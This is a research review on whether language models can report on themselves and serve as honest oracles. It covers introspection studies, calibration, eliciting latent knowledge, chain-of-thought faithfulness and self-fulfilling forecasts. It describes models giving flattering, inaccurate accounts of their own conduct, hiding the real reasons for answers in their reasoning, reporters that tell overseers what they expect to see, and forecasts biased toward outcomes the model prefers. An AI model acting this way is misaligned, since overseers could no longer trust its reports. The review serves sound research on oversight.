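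They created the characters in several ways. The simplest methods were a detailed prompt and a set of biographical facts placed before the question. They also fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in character. The most extensive method was a form of character training in which the model learns from a written constitution for the character and then from its own reflections in that role. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, caused here by training on bad medical advice.

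To look inside the network, Sturgeon and colleagues trained linear probes, like those Wu and Shi used for motives, to tell true statements from false ones. On their scale, 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also tested behaviour. They placed one of the false claims in the character's mouth, replied that many experts disagree, and checked whether the character stood by it. In another test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. The results for Llama were:

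| How the researchers changed the model | Shift of the probe towards "true" | Defends the false claim | Reasons as if it were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deep character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment (different claims) | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models gave the character's identity in 98 per cent of answers to questions about who they were. But they usually withdrew the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while still speaking in character. Models given the character only through a prompt defended these beliefs even less often. A general tendency to give way when challenged can't explain this, because the fine-tuned models defended claims that were true and accepted in the character's time in 65 per cent of cases. They defended falsehoods that the character would have rejected in only 0.5 per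 cent of cases.

Deep character training changed more than how the models played their roles. Llama's characters also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The effect on the probes was smaller in Qwen, whose deeply trained characters defended false beliefs 42 per cent of the time. The comparison with emergent misalignment is less direct, because the emergently misaligned models were tested on different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, and also defended ordinary false statements at high rates.

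The probes are weaker evidence than the behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may detect how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than whether the network treats it as true. Still, the two measures agree to some extent. Among the fine-tuned characters, the share of claims defended rose from about 7 per cent for those with low probe readings to 27 per cent for those with high ones.

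If a model playing Darwin says that the aether exists, it is predicting what Darwin would have said, and the answer is poor evidence of what the model would say in its own voice. The same caution should apply when a user has a model play an unrestricted version of itself and asks what it really wants, because the reply shows what the model predicts such a character would say. In either case, the user can repeat the question without the character, challenge the answer, or ask for something that depends on it, such as how to design an instrument to detect the aether.

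These checks are less useful when developers have trained the character deeply into the model. The model may then defend a false claim and reason from it, so consistency no longer shows that the claim is more than part of the role. Deleting the prompt may not remove the character either, but Sturgeon and colleagues kept the prompt in place, so they did not test this. It would be better to compare the model with its version from before the character training, but outside users can rarely do so.

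## How well do models report on themselves?

The simulated agent people most want to predict is the assistant itself. A company that has trained a model to act as an honest accountant wants to know, before giving it the books, what it will do if a manager asks it to enter a false date. Tests can answer this, but *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) points out that they cover only a small fraction of the situations a model will face, and that tests of long tasks with tools are expensive. Developers may therefore want to ask the model instead.

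### What only the model could know

A model could answer a question about itself correctly by using general knowledge of how AI assistants behave, which any other model could use just as well, or by using something inside itself that outsiders cannot see. Philosophers call the second kind of knowledge privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example. You know that you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or your words. A language model has privileged access if it has information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data would lack. If it lacks such access, there is no special reason to ask that model rather than another.

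A model can report accurately on itself without having special access to its own state. Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could identify its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, later work showed that the report depended on the sentence's style, not the temperature setting, so anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models'.

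### Training a model to predict itself

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that most later studies build on. The researchers recorded a model's answer to a prompt, then asked the model in a separate conversation about a property of the answer it would give, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. The model had to reply at once, without written reasoning. At first, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common value of the property. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent on sets of prompts not used in training.

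This improvement could come entirely from patterns in the examples, so Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same examples to predict the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. More data would probably not have closed this gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off after 10,000 examples. GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6 per cent of the time.

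Two further results are harder to explain by the training data. If a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 and "bat" 10, it should predict "a" as the second character with a probability of 70 per cent. On a task with lists of animals, Llama's stated probabilities were off by 8.7 points on average after training on itself, compared with 21.3 after the other kind of training. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, not their probabilities. Binder and colleagues also changed the behaviour of the trained GPT-4o by training it further on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without new training in self-prediction, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

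Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it internally predicts that it would continue with "Fuji", and then reports the second letter, "u". This would explain why the models could not predict the main character of a story they would write or the tone of a film review, since such texts are too long to work out in one step. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time. Predicting whether an accountant would give in to a manager is much the same problem. Binder and colleagues concede that the tasks on which models succeed have no practical use, because anyone can run the prompt and look at the answer.

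### Comparing a model with its near-copies

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a model can therefore predict itself best without any privileged access. They took pairs of sentences, S₁ and S₂, of which only one is grammatical, and measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigns:

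ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If a model has privileged access, its stated judgements should match its own probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a near-copy, such as a model trained the same way from different random starting values.

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models and found no such advantage. A model's stated judgements never correlated above 0.25 with any model's probabilities, including its own. The more alike two models were, the better one's judgements matched the other's probabilities, and a model matched its own probabilities no better than this trend would predict. The same was true when models chose between two next words, including in random strings of words where neither choice was correct. The models answered most of the grammar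 questions correctly, so they had understood the questions.

These results do not refute those of Binder and colleagues. Song and colleagues did not train the models in self-prediction, and their only near-copies were fairly small models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The altered GPT-4o also partly answers Song and colleagues' objection, because its predictions matched its new behaviour better than that of the original GPT-4o, a very close relative. But people normally question models that have not been trained in self-prediction, and the negative result is more relevant to those models.

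Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without special training did better, on average, at tasks about themselves than other models did at the same tasks (p = 0.021). In the four tasks, a model predicts one of the first ten words of its answer, predicts which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length, identifies which of five similar questions led to a given answer, and guesses a secret word from clues that another copy of it wrote. The result is modest evidence, because Naphade and colleagues did not control for similarity between models, and nearly every model scored over 90 per cent on the secret-word task.

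In their most striking result, GPT-5.2 had to predict immediately what it would choose in the dilemmas after reasoning. These predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its ordinary immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have access to their long-term behaviour. But asking a model to predict a considered choice may simply make it consider the dilemma more carefully. Their analysis of a Qwen model gives some support to this explanation, since the request spread the network's attention over more of the text. Another model might have predicted GPT-5.2's choices equally well.

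### A theory of AI assistants in general

Blandfort and Pawar tested the kind of forecast that a user would want. They tested nine models, including three frontier models that they ran both with and without reasoning. Their nine evaluations measure, among other things, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user wrongly objects, exploits a flawed scoring rule, lies under pressure or does what a company's policy forbids. Each evaluation measures a behaviour under several conditions. In the first example, the conditions are academic subjects, and a model might abandon 10 per cent of its correct answers in chemistry but 40 per cent in law. The table shows the average correlations between the forecasts and the measured rates.

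| What the model was given | Asked about itself | Asked about capable AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Self-reports were almost useless when models had only a description. Seeing the test questions helped, but it helped just as much when the model was not asked about itself. Showing a model its own results in other conditions raised the correlation to +0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached +0.28 when given the same records of the other model. The last column has a slight advantage because averaging several answers removes some noise. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with the other models'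 behaviour.

A model cannot show self-knowledge if all models behave alike, so they estimated how much of each behaviour was specific to the model:

1 − (r/c)²

The share of a model's measurable variation that is not shared with other models is 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 56 per cent. The measured share was about 4 per cent for success on knowledge questions, where models find the same subjects hard, and about 97 per cent in tests of an airline's customer-service agent. Models often differed substantially from other models without knowing how. Over all evaluations, the best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of other models, with a correlation of +0.53.

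The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was a more flattering answer. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On knowledge questions, where a high rate is good, they gave higher rates for themselves, so caution alone doesn't explain the difference. In tests of whether models use forbidden tools under pressure, self-reports were 42 points below the measured rates.

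The frontier models' self-reports were not significantly better than those of smaller models, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a modest improvement. Reasoning often improved forecasts from the test questions, but it improved forecasts about AI agents in general to the same extent. After controlling for other models' behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar found a small positive partial correlation (+0.12) between a model's forecasts from the test questions and its behaviour. This may reflect self-knowledge or just a better reading of the questions. They also could not fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

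Fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour brought narrow gains. Training a model to state its rates for whole conditions did not improve its forecasts from the exact questions, and training on single answers did not improve its reports of general tendencies. Training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to report. If a model gives in 30 per cent of the time and learns to say so, but the training lowers the true rate to 20 per cent, it will still report the old rate. A second round of training on the new figure may move the rate again.

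### Reporting an injected concept

Behavioural tests don't show what goes on inside the network. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the model's internal state directly and checked whether the model reported the change. To get a pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the network's activity when a prompt mentioned the word and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its mind, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything. The text was the same with and without an injection, so the model could not infer from it whether a pattern had been added.

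A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the injected concept, and then named it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best injection strength and point in the network. They never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreeing does not explain the result. A report can still be far from the state behind it, as in one failed trial where "ocean" was injected and the model denied detecting anything, but added that the ocean remained calm.

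Lindsey also inserted the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had earlier injected the concept of bread into the model's activity, the model tended to accept the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. Its judgement about what it had meant to say therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state.

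Most trials failed, and Lindsey stresses that beyond detecting the injection and naming the concept, the models may have made up everything in their reports, including descriptions of how the injection felt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel doubt in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that even the detection involves monitoring an internal state. They added trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these trials as injections. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers, the models could not tell these trials from real injections, so they may have detected only that something was odd. Lederman and Mahowald similarly argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models can detect a disturbance without reliably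 identifying its content.

Detecting a disturbance may also be rather easy. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's internal activity at one of nine sentences and asked it which one. Early in pretraining, a simple classifier could identify the sentence from this activity 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's answers were no better than chance. By the end of pretraining, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time. The classifier did better than chance even on a model with random weights (37.2 per cent, where chance is 11). A model may be able to report such an obvious disturbance without being able to report on its reasoning or goals.

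A model's denial is weak evidence too. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found clear internal signs that a Qwen model had detected injected concepts, even though its answers denied any injection. The signs faded in the last layers of the network. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Training helps even more. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which lightly fine-tuned models detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections and correctly named 71.2 per cent of new concepts, with no false alarms. Untrained models therefore report less about injections than they could, but nobody has shown that the skill extends to anything a developer would want to know about a model's character.

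### Running a copy instead of asking

Suppose the AI accountant knows that the manager wants a December date and is asked what it would have decided without knowing this. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, studied questions like this, where a model has to imagine not knowing something it knows. They gave Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. For each answer, they measured how far the log-odds of "yes" against "no" moved from the same model's log-odds without the information.

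Mentioning race and gender moved Qwen's log-odds by 1.34 on average, changing the odds by a factor of about 3.8. When Christian and Mazor asked the model to answer as it would if it didn't know these facts, its log-odds were 5.46 away from those it gave when the facts were left out, a factor of about 235. For GPT-4.1, the distance grew from 3.85 to 9.24. The request reduced some of the bias between groups, but the models were badly wrong about what they would have decided.

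People also struggle to ignore what they know, but a model can call a fresh copy of itself without giving it the facts. It can then observe the copy's decision instead of reporting what it thinks it would decide. When Christian and Mazor supplied the copy's answer, both models mostly adopted it, and their decisions came closer to those made without the facts than under any instruction tested.

Calling a copy of the model worked less well against flattery. In 60 disputes between the user and somebody else, the copy was given both sides without being told which was the user's. Qwen followed the copy's verdict 85 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 79 per cent. GPT-4.1 followed it more often when it favoured the user (83 per cent) than when it did not (76 per cent). Christian and Mazor regard departures from the verdict in the user's favour as knowing flattery, since the model had already received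 the neutral verdict. They also had to write the neutral prompts themselves, because the models seldom called a copy in these disputes and often left out necessary information when they did.

The method also requires someone to write down the exact situation, and a similar one may not be an adequate substitute. Blandfort and Pawar had a model invent scenarios similar to those in real evaluations and observed how the tested models behaved in them. This behaviour correlated at only +0.14 with behaviour in the real evaluations, although the correlation was +0.56 for scenarios involving blackmail and similar misconduct.

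### Which self-reports have earned some trust

Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation for both the successes and the failures. When a model is about to answer a prompt, the network's activity already contains simple properties of that answer, and training can teach the model to report them. No single computation contains how often the model gives in across hundreds of conversations, so the model could report that rate only if it had learned it as a fact. On this account, reports about the immediate answer deserve some trust after suitable training, as in the experiments of Binder and colleagues. Reports of an injected concept also deserve some trust if the user relies more on the model's detection of the concept than on its description of it.

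Tendencies that come from fine-tuning are an intermediate case. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices using random weights for different features. The models then reported these weights accurately, though perhaps from stored knowledge rather than by observing themselves. Betley and colleagues found that models that had learned to write insecure code could also describe their code as insecure. Song and colleagues suggest that ordinary text already links insecure code with descriptions of it as insecure. The reports of random weights are stronger evidence, because no text could have linked those weights to the model beforehand.

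The evidence on explanations is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer helps others predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a different model does, even a stronger one. Some of that advantage may come from reasoning that only the model had seen, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Both improved, but neither predicted its own answers better than the other model did after training on the same data. An explanation can therefore be a useful hypothesis about why the accountant refused an invoice, and the company can test it by changing the invoice.

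A general assurance such as "I would never backdate an invoice" deserves the least trust. If the company cannot test the accountant in the situation it worries about, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model's behaviour, or showing the model the situation and asking what capable AI agents in general would do. Both methods predict the accountant's behaviour about as well as its own answer does, and are less biased in its favour.

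## When can a model's answer be used as an oracle's?

A company that asks a model how AI agents would handle a suspicious invoice, and acts on the reply, is already using the model as an oracle. People could also ask an oracle about epidemics, banks or the results of a research plan. Suppose a central bank asks a model how likely depositors are to rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank this month, and the model answers 5 per cent. This answer can mislead in four ways. The model may lack information about how nervous the depositors are. It may have evidence of a higher risk but give the figure its trainers would have believed. Its answer may be biased towards an outcome it prefers. Or the answer may be right until the central bank publishes it and depositors react.

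### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. For example, about 70 per cent of the events to which it gives a 70 per cent chance should take place. Researchers measure this by sorting forecasts into bands and comparing the average forecast in each band, p̄_b, with the share of events that happened, ȳ_b. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the share of the N forecasts that fall in each band:

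ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

If one bank in twenty suffers a run, a forecaster who answers "5 per cent" for every bank is calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for telling sound banks from failing ones. The Brier score rewards forecasts both for calibration and for telling such cases apart. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. As long as the forecast cannot affect the event, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their honest probability.

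Models can be badly calibrated about their own abilities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that proved to be clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 61.7 per cent, but it settled only nine, or 10.3 per cent. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50 per cent every time. The forecasts were still useful for choosing which conjectures to try first, since the model settled 4 of the 17 to which it gave at least a 75 per cent chance and 5 of the other 70. These results probably exaggerate its overconfidence, because the list included only conjectures for which its estimate was high.

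Models do much better at forecasting world events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten leading AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. The AI team was behind by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. By summer the gap was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

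In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that some of the supposedly harder questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, require little more than a sports database. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but it is right that such questions are unlike most that a government would ask an oracle.

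Equally accurate models can differ in calibration. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave agents 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026 and let them search only material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were about equally accurate, but their calibration errors were 0.058 and 0.110. On the 54 questions with a price on the prediction market Polymarket, the leading agents did about as well as the market. But on about a quarter of all questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50 per cent, with or without search. This was partly because published opinion was sometimes wrong. For example, every forecast the agents found for one film's opening was too high.

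Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, found instead that every model they tested forecast less accurately than the market. The models could not run their own searches and worked from a fixed set of search results. In the cases where they trailed the market most, missing information explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. Switching to another search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between models. Anyone using a model as an oracle therefore needs to know what information it had as well as which model it is.

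More capable models can also be worse forecasters when rapid growth suddenly ends. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) showed models the rising phase of simulated epidemics and asked for a range of future case numbers. Across 27 models, capability correlated at −0.62 with the quality of these forecasts. When the numbers grew linearly before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61. The more capable models recognised the exponential growth and extended it too far.

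Knowing about the danger did not always help. When forecasting Brazilian prices for the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but it still followed the trend, and its central forecast was about seven million times too high. Yes-or-no questions can hide such errors. If an epidemic ends at 900 cases, a model that expected 2,000 and one that expected 2 million may score equally badly on whether cases will exceed 1,000.

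### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model with a good forecasting record may still answer falsely where nobody can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrated this problem with the example of a guarded diamond, which Hubinger and colleagues later used. In the paper's version, a program searches for a security plan after which a predictive network predicts that the camera will show the diamond in place. The program may choose a plan that covers the lens with a picture of the diamond. The network has to represent the picture to predict the footage correctly, so it contains information that a person watching the footage lacks.

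Developers could add a reporter, a component that reads the network's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would train it on cases that people have labelled. They want it to become a direct translator, which reports what the network represents. But it could also become a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer.

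The two reporters agree whenever people judge correctly, so developers cannot use those cases to tell which one they have trained. Wrong labels favor the human simulator. If people label 10,000 cases and a trick fools them in 20, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,980 and scores lower because it answers the other 20 correctly. Removing the 20 wrong labels would only make the scores equal.

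The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal that uses pairs of cases with identical footage. In one case the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to answer both the same way, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could get this reward by basing its answers on a hidden detail unrelated to the diamond.

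*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model under oversight of varying quality, tells it how good the oversight is, and later asks for answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. If the model has learned how judgements change as oversight improves, it may be able to predict those of an evaluator better than any real one. But an ideal evaluator, like an ideal adviser, doesn't exist, so nobody can check the model's answers against the evaluator's actual judgements.

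The same difficulty affects questions about simulated agents. If developers reward a model for convincing answers about what an honest accountant would do when no one is watching, it may learn what the developers expect of honest accountants.

### Does the stated reasoning give the real reason?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning might reveal what they know. To do so, it has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes that each step should affect the answer. If a step can be replaced by its opposite without changing the answer, it was irrelevant. The reasoning should also be complete, because a reader who doesn't know about one of the answer's causes cannot predict when the answer will change.

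One way to test completeness is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours option C. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young's test of 12 open models found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. On average, the models acknowledged hints about the user's opinion 53.9 per cent of the time. Training methods predicted faithfulness better than size did, and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a result consistent with this from a different test on 16 frontier models.

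A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, but they may leave it out simply because the final answer is shorter. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually miss the real reason. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

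Incomplete reasoning can still be useful for monitoring. Baker and colleagues, cited by Young, argue that reasoning need not match the model's internal computation exactly to reveal dangerous behaviour. Its usefulness depends on how developers train the model. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded exploiting hints, the model used them more often but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

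### When the model prefers one outcome

Marks and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences affect its predictions. They wrote a message in which a user offers the assistant one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. The assistant is to calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, and to write a program to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stops just after "it came up", and the model continues it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent.

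They repeated this with 50 combinations, pairing each of five tasks the model likes with each of five it dislikes and assigning heads and tails both ways. The post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it liked. Its base model usually gave each side about 50 per cent, so the bias came from post-training.

Marks and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that the model may have learned to expect stories in which events go the Assistant's way. Like the first two, preferences in the network itself and a spillover of the Assistant's traits, this could distort an oracle's answers.

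The distortion in a coin flip is easy to see because everyone knows the right probability. A smaller distortion would be hard to notice in a forecast about whether a government will restrict the model's use. If a preference tripled the odds, a true probability of 20 per cent would become 43 per cent, which looks like an ordinary forecast. Refusals are easier to detect. In Wang and colleagues' forecasting test, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some questions, mostly political ones, so the researchers could see which answers were missing.

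The experiment does not show how large the effect is in real forecasts. The model was continuing a user's message, not answering a direct question about probability.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

An honest oracle with no preferences could still cause a bank run. Suppose the chance of a run is 5 per cent if the published forecast is below 50 per cent, and 95 per cent otherwise. The oracle could then publish either 5 per cent or 95 per cent and be correct, because the forecast itself calms or alarms depositors. Over many such banks, an oracle that always published 95 per cent would be perfectly calibrated.

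Scoring the oracle on accuracy does not stop it from choosing a forecast that causes a bank run. If the probability of a run after publication equals the published probability p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p), where lower is better. Forecasts of 5 per cent and 95 per cent would therefore both have an expected score of 0.0475. If panic made a run 99 per cent likely, publishing 99 per cent would have an expected score of 0.0099, so training for accuracy would favour the forecast that ruins the bank.

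Some forecasts make themselves wrong instead. Suppose the government guarantees all deposits whenever the forecast is 50 per cent or higher. The chance of a bank run is 5 per cent with the guarantee and 95 per cent without it, so no published probability can be correct. The oracle would get its best expected score by answering about 50 per cent, which is about 45 percentage points from the true probability in either case.

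Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is designed to remove the incentive to influence events. After the oracle answers, a random process usually passes the answer on to people, and the oracle receives no score. Occasionally the process hides the answer from everyone, and the trainers later score it against what happened. In the original bank example, depositors who see no forecast stay calm, so the chance of a run is 5 per cent. If the oracle reports q, its expected score is

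(q − 0.05)² + 0.05 × 0.95

This is lowest when q is 5 per cent. The oracle gains nothing by reporting 95 per cent, because nobody reads the answers that are used to score it.

The method has three drawbacks. If the process hides one answer in a hundred, trainers need about 50,000 questions to get 500 scores. Nobody can read a hidden answer when it is given, even if it contains an urgent warning. The answers also describe what would happen if nobody read them. In the example with the guarantee, the oracle would report a 95 per cent chance of a run, and publishing this would lower the chance to 5 per cent. The forecast would be a valuable warning of what happens without the guarantee, but it would be wrong about what happens after publication.

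Hiding one oracle's answer may not be enough if others answer the same question. If a copy publishes a forecast of 95 per cent, depositors will panic, and the first oracle would then be right to report 95 per cent even though nobody sees its answer. Two copies that reason alike could confirm each other's alarming forecasts.

Language models in pretraining are partly like counterfactual oracles, because they predict text that already exists, which their predictions cannot change. Training on people's ratings instead rewards a model for its effect on the reader. Later models may also be trained on text that earlier models wrote. Even if training creates no incentive to influence events, it cannot guarantee how a model will respond to a new kind of question.

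### Paying for advice about actions

The problem gets harder when people use forecasts to choose what to do. In a decision market, traders predict the results of several possible actions, and the decision-maker takes the one with the best predicted result. Bets on the other actions are void, because nobody finds out what their results would have been.

Paying an expert for accuracy can reward false forecasts when the forecasts influence the decision. Suppose a central bank can either close a troubled bank or lend it money, and asks an expert how likely the bank is to be open next year in each case. The true probabilities are 0 per cent if it is closed and 60 per cent if it gets the loan. An expert who forecasts honestly and is paid for a low Brier score would expect a score of 0 if the central bank closes the bank and 0.24 if it lends. The expert can therefore gain by claiming that the bank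 would fail even with a loan. The central bank then closes the bank, so the forecast about lending is never tested.

Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 how to remove this incentive. The decision-maker must give every action some chance of being taken and give more weight to the scores for unlikely actions. If the central bank lends only 1 per cent of the time, it multiplies the score for the loan forecast by 100 whenever it does lend. On average, each forecast then counts equally, however likely the action is. But to keep the expert honest, the central bank must sometimes take an action it believes is wrong.

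Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2021) studied a decision-maker who always follows a single expert's recommendation. They showed that the expected value of the recommended action is then the only thing that payments can give the expert a reason to report honestly. The central bank could learn how good the expert thinks the loan would be, on the bank's own scale of values, but it could not use payments to get an honest forecast of everything the loan would lead to.

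### A predictor without goals

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It would consider many explanations of the evidence and give probabilities that reflect uncertainty about which is correct. People could also use it to judge whether another AI system's planned action is too dangerous.

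*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes how Scientist AI would separate facts from what people say about them. "The diamond is in the vault" and "a guard wrote that the diamond is in the vault" are different statements with different probabilities. An ordinary language model can assign the highest probability to an answer that states a widespread false belief. Scientist AI would let users ask about the facts themselves, including those nobody has observed.

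The design also penalises contradictory probabilities. Suppose the system gives an 80 per cent chance that a picture is covering the lens, and a 90 per cent chance that the diamond is gone if it is. To be consistent, it must then give at least a 72 per cent chance that the diamond is gone, so it cannot also report that the diamond is probably safe.

However, a false account can be consistent throughout. Even if people have checked every example of a "fact" used in training, the system might learn that "fact" means whatever people would conclude after checking. The paper claims to solve only part of the problem, and only for knowledge that the system can put into words. The system may also represent something important that has no ordinary description.

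Removing goals addresses biased predictions more directly, provided that training really produces a system without them. It does not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, since 5 and 95 per cent are both accurate answers about the bank, so developers would still have to ask the system what would happen if nobody read its answer. People could also make the predictor part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out that action. Scientist AI is therefore a promising design for an oracle, but its safety would depend on how people train it and use its answers.

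### Checks a user can make

| Check | What it can reveal | Does it need an observed outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare past forecasts with events | Poor accuracy or calibration | Yes |
| Score forecasts that nobody read | Errors hidden by self-fulfilling forecasts | Yes |
| Ask related questions | Contradictions | No |
| Change a factor the model called decisive | Unfaithful reasoning | No |
| Change which outcome the model would prefer | Biased predictions | No |
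| Check a proof of the answer | Mistakes in the proof | No |

A good record of past forecasts is the strongest evidence, and it can help to correct future answers. If events that a model gives an 80 per cent chance happen only 40 per cent of the time, the user can adjust for this. The correction may fail for a different kind of question. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found that models' probabilities for football results were roughly calibrated, but no one could have inferred ChatGPT's overconfidence in mathematics from that result.

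Asking a model related questions can expose errors before any outcome is known. If it gives a bank run an 8 per cent chance this month and a 5 per cent chance this year, at least one of those figures must be wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent, describes a similar test of a model's stated reasons, in which the user changes the factor the model called decisive and checks whether its answer changes. The user can also test for biased predictions by keeping the evidence the same and changing what the result would mean for the model, as in the coin-flip experiment.

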